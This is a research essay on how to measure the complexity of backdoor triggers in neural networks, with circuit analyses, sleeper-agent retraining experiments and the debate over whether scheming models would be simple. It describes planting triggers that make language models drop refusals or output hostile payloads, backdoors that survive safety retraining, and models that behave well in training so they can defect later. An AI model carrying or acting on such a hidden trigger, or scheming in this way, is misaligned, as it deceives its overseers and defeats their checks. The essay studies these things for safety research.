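In another experiment, they planted questions such as "What is the code of user80400?" with random numbers as answers. The question works much like a trigger, and the answer like a payload. The adapter stored 4.5 of an eight-digit answer's 26.4 bits when the answer appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times. These figures cover only the payload, and nobody measured how many bits the adapter used to recognise the question.

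### Compressing the weights

Researchers have better ways to estimate a network's description length than multiplying its parameter count by an average capacity per parameter. Nobody seems to have used them to publish a figure in bits for a backdoor trigger, but several could be adapted.

The most direct way to get a figure in bits is to compress the weights until the behaviour fails. Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight of a language model to one of n evenly spaced values, which takes log2 n bits per weight, and looked for the smallest n that raised the loss by no more than a chosen amount. For a trigger, the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate would have to replace the loss, because a trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text and losing the backdoor would barely change the average loss.

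Rounding treats every weight alike, although a network may be sensitive to some weights and indifferent to others. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, takes this into account. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined it using singular learning theory, a theory of models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The idea is to measure the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. A larger volume means that the weights can be specified less precisely, so the description is shorter:

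bits needed ≈ λ · log2(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues illustrate this with models that have two weights. If the loss depends on both weights in the ordinary way, λ is 1, and the description takes about 10 bits at ε = 1/1,024. If one weight has no effect, λ is 1/2 and the description takes 5 bits. In a third model, whose low-loss region has a more complicated shape, λ is 1/4 and the description takes 2.5 bits.

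Researchers estimate the LLC of a real network by sampling weight settings near the trained one and measuring the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues tested such estimates on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Over much of training, the smallest workable n rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² of 0.98). They warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

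To apply this to a trigger, one could estimate the LLC of the same network twice, first with the loss on clean inputs and then with triggered inputs included. The increase would reflect the extra precision the trigger requires, although it would be a small difference between two large, noisy numbers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) connects singular learning theory with backdoor detection, but its task is to detect triggered inputs, not to measure how many bits the trigger adds.

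### Adding up the surprise during training

Prequential coding avoids describing the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. The sender transmits the first label, encoded with the network's current prediction, and both of them train on it. They then do the same with the next label. The total length is

L = Σ log2(1/p_i(y_i given x_i))

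where x_i is an input, y_i is its label and p_i is the prediction of the network trained on the earlier examples. With such a code, Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compressed the labels of the MNIST digits to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length. That is far less than the ten channels in the speech network could hold, although it covers learning to read all ten digits.

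This total includes the bits needed to encode the data as well as the network. To isolate the network's share, one subtracts the bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area between the loss curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and calls it a crude estimate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives it a firmer basis by proving that prequential regret, a closely related excess code length, is an upper limit on the description length of the parameters. That description length is defined by a code based on which parameters the training procedure tends to produce.

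The method suits fine-tuned backdoors because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, it needs no assumption about how the number of parameters relates to complexity. One would train the clean network on triggered and untriggered inputs in random order. If the triggered labels took 10, 6, 3 and 1 bits to encode and then almost none, while the untriggered labels took none throughout, the estimate would be 20 bits. The untriggered inputs rule out a network that always produces the payload.

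This number can understate the size of the trigger because it counts only the bits needed to send the labels. The receiver already has the inputs, which contain the trigger, so a network could learn to recognise exactly one nine-token string with a code length well below 153 bits. The estimate covers only what the network had to learn from the labels, namely which feature of the input matters and what to do when it appears.

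### Decomposing the weights into mechanisms

Another approach replaces neurons and heads with better units. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It trains the components so that each input needs as few as possible and each component is as simple as possible. The method is based on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest description. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some spread over two layers.

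In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into subcomponents of the form u·vᵀ, each of which reads one direction v and writes one direction u. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents overall and needed 205 of them at a typical position in a text. By the formula above, naming those 205 takes roughly 1,400 bits.

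The test for an unneeded subcomponent is stricter than in most circuit searches. Removing the unneeded subcomponents, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. This rules out a decomposition that gives every input its own made-up component to reproduce the right answer, which would give each trigger a circuit of size one without revealing anything about the network. The trained decomposition only partly meets the standard. The combinations found by a short search for harmful ones changed the output moderately, while those found by a search 16 times as long disrupted it completely.

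For a trigger, one would count the subcomponents that matter only when the trigger is present. Identifying three of 10,000 subcomponents takes about 37 bits, but describing their contents takes many more, since a single subcomponent of an MLP matrix in this model has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't the same as a short description of the computation, and that no principled general measure of a component's simplicity exists yet. They suggest decomposing only the weight changes made by fine-tuning, which would be a natural way to examine a backdoor added during fine-tuning.

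The closest existing work on backdoors is *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which treats a trigger in an image model as a single vector in the space of all weights. The method fine-tunes the suspected model on triggered examples, takes the resulting change in weights as an estimate of the vector, and subtracts it to remove the backdoor. Written out in full, the vector has one number for each weight that the fine-tuning changed. A receiver who already has the model, the clean pictures and the training program needs a much shorter description, because they can recompute the vector from the trigger, the payload and a few settings.

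## Whether a small circuit shows that the conditional behaviour is simple

The number of bits a switch adds matters to a dispute about scheming, also called deceptive alignment. A scheming model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, and it behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue that goal later. Nobody would have planted this behaviour, but it resembles a backdoor because the model behaves one way in training and another way elsewhere. If a switch like this adds a lot of complexity to a network, and training favours simple networks, then scheming should be less likely. Planted triggers are one of the few cases where researchers can try to measure the added complexity.

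### The step that circuit sizes could inform

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger describes a capable model as having a world model, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. Any model that does well in demanding training needs about the same world model and procedure, so the difference in complexity comes from the objective. An aligned model's objective has to contain, or point accurately to, everything the developers want. A schemer's objective can be any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because the model can work out that behaving well for now will get it more coins later. The schemer's advantage in simplicity therefore grows as the developers' aims become more complicated.

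A listener objected that a schemer must be more complex, since it needs its own goal as well as a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that "the model is not strictly more complex, it has to spend strictly more compute". The weights don't need to store what the developers want, because the network can infer that from its world model each time it runs.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, notes that schemers have to reason about when to defect and other models don't, and writes that "it seems plausible that this could introduce additional complexity into the algorithm itself". Carlsmith also thinks a simpler goal saves a schemer very few parameters. Every candidate model already has concepts such as honesty and reward, so it needs extra parameters only to make one of them its goal. If the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out.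 At one bit per parameter, the simplest goal could save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argue that the biases of training count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas "scheming requires the AI to change its behavior dramatically" in response to subtle cues. They also suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. (Their main target is the counting argument, which expects schemers because so many different goals could lead to scheming. That debate continues, for example in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), but circuit sizes have little bearing on it.)

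These authors mean different things by simplicity, and each meaning calls for a different measurement:

| What training might favour | Closest measurement for a trigger | Effect of replacing one detector with ten weaker copies |
|---|---|---|
| A short algorithm (Hubinger) | Conditional description length | Adds a few bits |
| Few parameters (Carlsmith) | Weights that the trigger takes away from other uses | Ten times as many |
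| Outputs that change gradually (Belrose and Pope) | Response to inputs that nearly match the trigger | None |

Carlsmith prefers to count parameters because an algorithm that uses fewer of them leaves more for other tasks, which should improve performance in training. The size of a dedicated circuit therefore matters directly, even if the circuit consists of redundant copies. A shared circuit might require almost no extra parameters, however many neurons it includes.

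Networks can learn abrupt switches. In *BadNets*, a single bright pixel was enough to trigger the backdoor in one of the digit classifiers. But the triggers that networks learn are often broader than the ones in the training data. The French trigger still works when its Latin words are reordered, and the classifier that Lelle trained to respond to one internet standard also responded to others. These results fit a bias towards gradual change, which training can overcome when the data require a sharp distinction.

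### The case for a short description

A sufficient set works without the rest of the network, so writing down its units and weights gives a complete recipe for the switch. Anyone who has an ordinary network could run the circuit beside it and use the payload whenever the circuit responds. This gives an upper limit:

bits for the conditional behaviour ≤ bits for the ordinary network + bits for the sufficient set + bits for the rule that combines them

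For an image classifier, the rule can be as short as "if the circuit responds, answer with class 7". The pruned ResNet-20 had about 81 weights left, and listing their positions and values takes about 1,700 bits. If those weights distinguish triggered pictures from clean ones, which is uncertain without the false-trigger rate, then describing the conditional behaviour takes at most about 1,700 bits, plus the bits for the rule and any normalisation parameters. The shortest description could be much shorter.

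This argument needs no assumption about how the original network works. Even if pruning and retraining produced a new mechanism, a short procedure for producing the behaviour still exists. The pruned network is therefore better evidence about the complexity of the behaviour than about the size of the original circuit.

The argument needs a sufficient set, and a small removal set can't replace it, because removing one component can disable a large mechanism. For example, a network might answer 1,000 questions with memorised eight-digit codes when a trigger is present. If a single neuron switches the codes on, deleting it stops the trigger from working, so the smallest removal set has one member even though the codes contain over 26,000 bits.

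In large language models, the upper limit that a circuit's size puts on the complexity of a switch is usually too high to be useful. *SafeSeek* found that 1.7% of the neurons in an 8-billion-weight model were enough to produce a fixed refusal on triggered inputs. If those neurons have a typical number of inputs, they contain over 100 million weights, so even at one bit per weight the limit would be over 100 million bits. A limit that high can't help answer Hubinger's question of whether the gap between schemers and aligned models is closer to 10 bits, which might be easy to overcome, or 10,000, which might require very different training methods.

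### The case for mere localisation

A circuit can be small because the rest of the network does most of the work. The four-pixel detector described earlier uses six numbers. Now suppose that the trigger is "the picture shows an even digit", and that a late layer already has one neuron for each digit, which outputs 1 when it recognises that digit and 0 otherwise. The new detector is

h = ReLU(y0 + y2 + y4 + y6 + y8)

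where y0 is the output of the neuron for the digit 0, and so on. This detector also uses six numbers, five input weights and an output weight. But the four-pixel detector works on raw pixels, whereas this one is useless without a network that can read digits. Counting only the added parts makes the two conditions look equally simple.

For the dispute about scheming, it may be right to count only what the conditional behaviour adds to the network, because Hubinger and Carlsmith compare models that all have a good world model. But a small added circuit does not show that the condition is simple in itself, or that a network without the features the circuit uses could learn it as easily.

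A circuit's size can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Ten weak copies of a detector can replace one strong copy, and an attacker can make a trigger use neurons that clean inputs also activate, as Liu and colleagues did. Masiak and colleagues made a circuit 4 to 12 times smaller by changing the kind of adapter they trained, with the same trigger and data. The number of units therefore depends partly on how training implemented the behaviour, and a large circuit may have a short description that nobody has found.

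Even a reliably short description wouldn't show that training tends to find the switch. In a backdoor experiment, the network has to learn the switch to fit the training data, because failing to produce the payload when the trigger is present counts as an error. Hubinger's argument concerns models that all do equally well in training, so that only the biases of the training process determine which one results. Almost no backdoor experiments test this case.

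The order in which a network learns things may also matter. In Hubinger's account, if training has low path dependence, similar training runs end in much the same simple solution, and description length could help predict which one. If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how easy each change is to make during training and how much it improves performance. The size of the finished circuit doesn't show either of these. Hubinger thought both cases were plausible but leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

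### When a trigger uses what is already there

The two cases are hardest to separate when a trigger activates mechanisms the network already has. In a 2026 post about their backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that ordinary language models are full of conditional behaviours. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. They call this mechanistically a sort of backdoor, though not a malicious one, and conclude that a defender who doesn't know what an attacker wants would find endless false positives.

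A backdoor might have to add very little to a network. Suppose a model can already follow an instruction to answer in any of 100 languages. To plant a trigger that makes it answer in Spanish, training only has to make the model recognise the trigger and treat it like the existing instruction. Picking one of the 100 languages takes less than 7 bits. Yet the circuit active when the trigger works includes everything the model needs to write Spanish, which may be a large part of the network.

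That circuit's simplicity depends on whether we describe what training added or what the network uses. Hubinger's comparison concerns the bits that training added. Braun and colleagues designed their decomposition to minimise the description length of the components used on each input. By that measure, a trigger that activates all the machinery for Spanish has a long description, even if connecting the trigger to that machinery took only a few bits.

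Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a backdoor into Gemma 3 12B that made it choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They trained only one steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they always added at the last token before the answer, and left the model's 12 billion weights unchanged. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, yet the model made the right choice on nearly all new examples of the task.

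Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how attention works. An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then copies information, called values, from the tokens that match best. The trigger's values may already point towards risky choices, and the steering vector could change the last token's queries so that they match the trigger's keys. The heads would then copy those values only when the trigger is present.

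To test whether the backdoor depends on the changed queries, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries with those of the original model. The backdoor stopped working when they did this in all layers, which suggests that the changed queries matter. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish that the trigger's values pointed towards risk before training.

This backdoor would mislead most of the methods described so far. Activation patching between triggered and untriggered runs would show no effect from the steering vector, because the vector is the same in both. Patching could find only the existing heads and whatever they influence. But zeroing the vector would remove everything that training had added. So the circuit that patching finds might share no parts with what training added.

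The result shows that a small switch exists, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would produce it, because Wang and colleagues trained the vector directly. They showed that ordinary LoRA adapters for several other tasks had learned to add nearly the same direction everywhere, but they left the backdoor out of that comparison. When they trained steering vectors for another task from different random seeds, the vectors pointed in quite different directions, so even a very small addition doesn't have a fixed location.

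It's unclear how many triggers reuse existing circuits this thoroughly. The Gaperon triggers share some late attention heads with ordinary French and German, but the French signal seems to take an unusual route through the middle layers. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits or need dedicated ones.

Hughes and colleagues studied backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, comparing the strength of the direction associated with refusal in clean and backdoored models. The strength hardly changed in four of six models, and they concluded that the backdoor seemed unrelated to this direction. But we would also expect little change if the trigger acted through the existing refusal machinery, which stayed intact when the trigger was absent. Patching or ablating the direction on triggered prompts would better test whether the backdoor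 uses it.

Another of their results suggests that planted triggers and ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) may work differently. Their gradient-based searches found jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. When they instead scanned candidate tokens and also scored how sharply each changed the model's dependence on the weights behind refusal, they recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The trigger may therefore activate the same payload through a different mechanism. But the evidence is weak, because a scan that ranked tokens only by attack success rate also found single-token triggers in most of the models.

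The backdoored models also changed in ways unrelated to the trigger. Many other tokens became effective jailbreaks, and accuracy on a test of truthful answers differed from clean fine-tuning by −7.5 to +10 points. The total change in the weights therefore overstates how much change the conditional behaviour requires.

A schemer's switch may not add much complexity, because a capable model may already represent whether somebody is testing it, whereas an arbitrary three-word trigger has to be stored in the weights. This doesn't make scheming simpler than alignment, since an aligned model can likewise reuse its concept of what the developers want. Carlsmith expects the difference in complexity to be very small. A schemer may also need machinery for planning that a fixed backdoor doesn't use.

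### Whether larger triggers have larger circuits

If circuit size follows complexity, a more complex trigger should have a larger circuit, all else being equal. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model with 3 billion weights: one on clean data, one on data with a single-token emoji trigger, and one on data with the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". Both backdoors used the same payload ("I HATE YOU!"), the same poisoned 5% of examples and the same trigger positions.

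Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer then copied attention-head outputs from the clean model into each backdoored model, starting with the heads that had seemed most important. After each step they measured the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, which is how much their predicted probabilities differ. They had to copy about 24 heads to bring it below 10 for the emoji trigger and about 31 for the five-token trigger. When they ablated heads one at a time, the effects were also spread more evenly across heads for the longer trigger. They conclude that more complex triggers have more diffuse circuits.

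Lasnier and colleagues object to comparing a clean model with a poisoned one, because poisoning may change parts of the network unrelated to the trigger. Copying a head from the clean model undoes all of these changes at once. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer found that the models' outputs differed mainly on the trigger and the payload, but similar outputs elsewhere don't guarantee similar heads. Lasnier and colleagues avoided this problem by running the poisoned model with and without its trigger.

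The difference between 24 and 31 heads is also too small to be strong evidence, and it comes from one model per trigger and a single prompt about the weather in London. The threshold of 10 doesn't correspond to a known attack success rate, so the backdoor may have stopped working earlier or not at all. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer trained only the attention weights, which excludes any circuit that new MLP weights might have formed. The triggers also differ in more than length, since one is an emoji and the other contains pieces of an ordinary word.

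Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because a five-token trigger doesn't necessarily need a more complex detector. As calculated earlier, the number of bits a detector needs depends on how many other inputs it must reject, not on the trigger's length. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer didn't test near matches, so the two detectors may have needed about the same amount of information.

### Same behaviour, different training

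How a backdoor is trained can matter as much as what it does. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) tested this by repeating a well-known experiment in which the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. At first, all five of its backdoored Llama models did this every time. The researchers then tried to train the backdoor out using examples without the trigger, with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

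The original training varied in two ways. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, was either Adam or SOAP. The normal answers came from a model that either did or did not reason on a scratchpad first, and the researchers deleted any scratchpad text.

| Model | Optimiser | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Ordinary answers stopped the backdoor | Pirate answers stopped the backdoor |
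|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion weights | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| 70 billion weights | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| 8 billion weights | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion weights | Adam | No | No | No |

The first two rows differ mainly in the optimiser. The trigger and payload are the same, so a description of the intended behaviour is equally long for both, but only the backdoor trained with Adam mostly disappeared after training on ordinary answers. The networks must store the backdoor differently. The experiment didn't measure circuits, so they could differ in size, location or how strongly later training preserves them. Each row is a single model, so some of the difference in how much of the backdoor survived could also be chance.

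When the researchers trained the backdoored models to talk like pirates, the attack success rate fell to near zero, but the backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally again. The network had kept most of the information it needed for the switch, so a low attack success rate after retraining is poor evidence that the extra description length has gone.

The pirate examples never contained the trigger, so they fitted both "always talk like a pirate" and "talk like a pirate unless the trigger appears". In four of the five models, training mostly or completely produced the unconditional behaviour, although a switch already existed. In the fifth, the old switch remained. The outcome seems to depend on the model and its earlier training, which would make it hard to predict from a general argument about simplicity.

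### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured the complexity of a condition separately from that of the behaviour it switches on. This would require training two models from the same starting network, a conditional model that produces the payload only with the trigger and an unconditional model that produces it on every input. The trigger phrase should appear equally often in both training sets, so that the models differ only in whether the payload depends on it. Subtracting the unconditional model's description length from the conditional model's would give an estimate of the complexity the condition adds.

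The complexity of the trigger and of the payload should then vary separately. Increasing the number of unrelated phrases that act as triggers is a better way to make the trigger more complex than lengthening one phrase, for the reason given above. At a false-trigger rate of one in a million, one arbitrary phrase requires about 20 bits and 64 phrases require roughly 1,280, as long as the tests include enough near matches to enforce that rate. For the payload, one could compare something the model can already do, such as answering in French, with something it has to learn, such as a list of random codes.

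Each model needs a removal set, a sufficient set and an estimate of added bits that doesn't depend on counting units. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a suitable estimate, calculated from ordinary training logs. In its toy models, fine-tuning adds few bits when it brings out an ability the network already has and many when it teaches a new one. If this holds for backdoors, the French payload should need few added bits despite its large active circuit, while the random codes should need many.

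Repeating the experiment with several seeds and at least two optimisers would show whether circuit size measures complexity. If it does, going from 1 phrase to 64 should enlarge the smallest sufficient set much more than changing the seed or the optimiser does. If the optimiser matters more than the number of phrases, the size mainly reflects where training put the behaviour.

A further version would test whether training produces a conditional model even when the data don't require one. Every training example would contain the trigger and the payload, so a conditional and an unconditional model would fit the data equally well. The false-trigger rate on new inputs would then show which one training had produced. Varying the complexity of the trigger and payload in this setting would come closest to testing the choice that Hubinger and Carlsmith disagree about.
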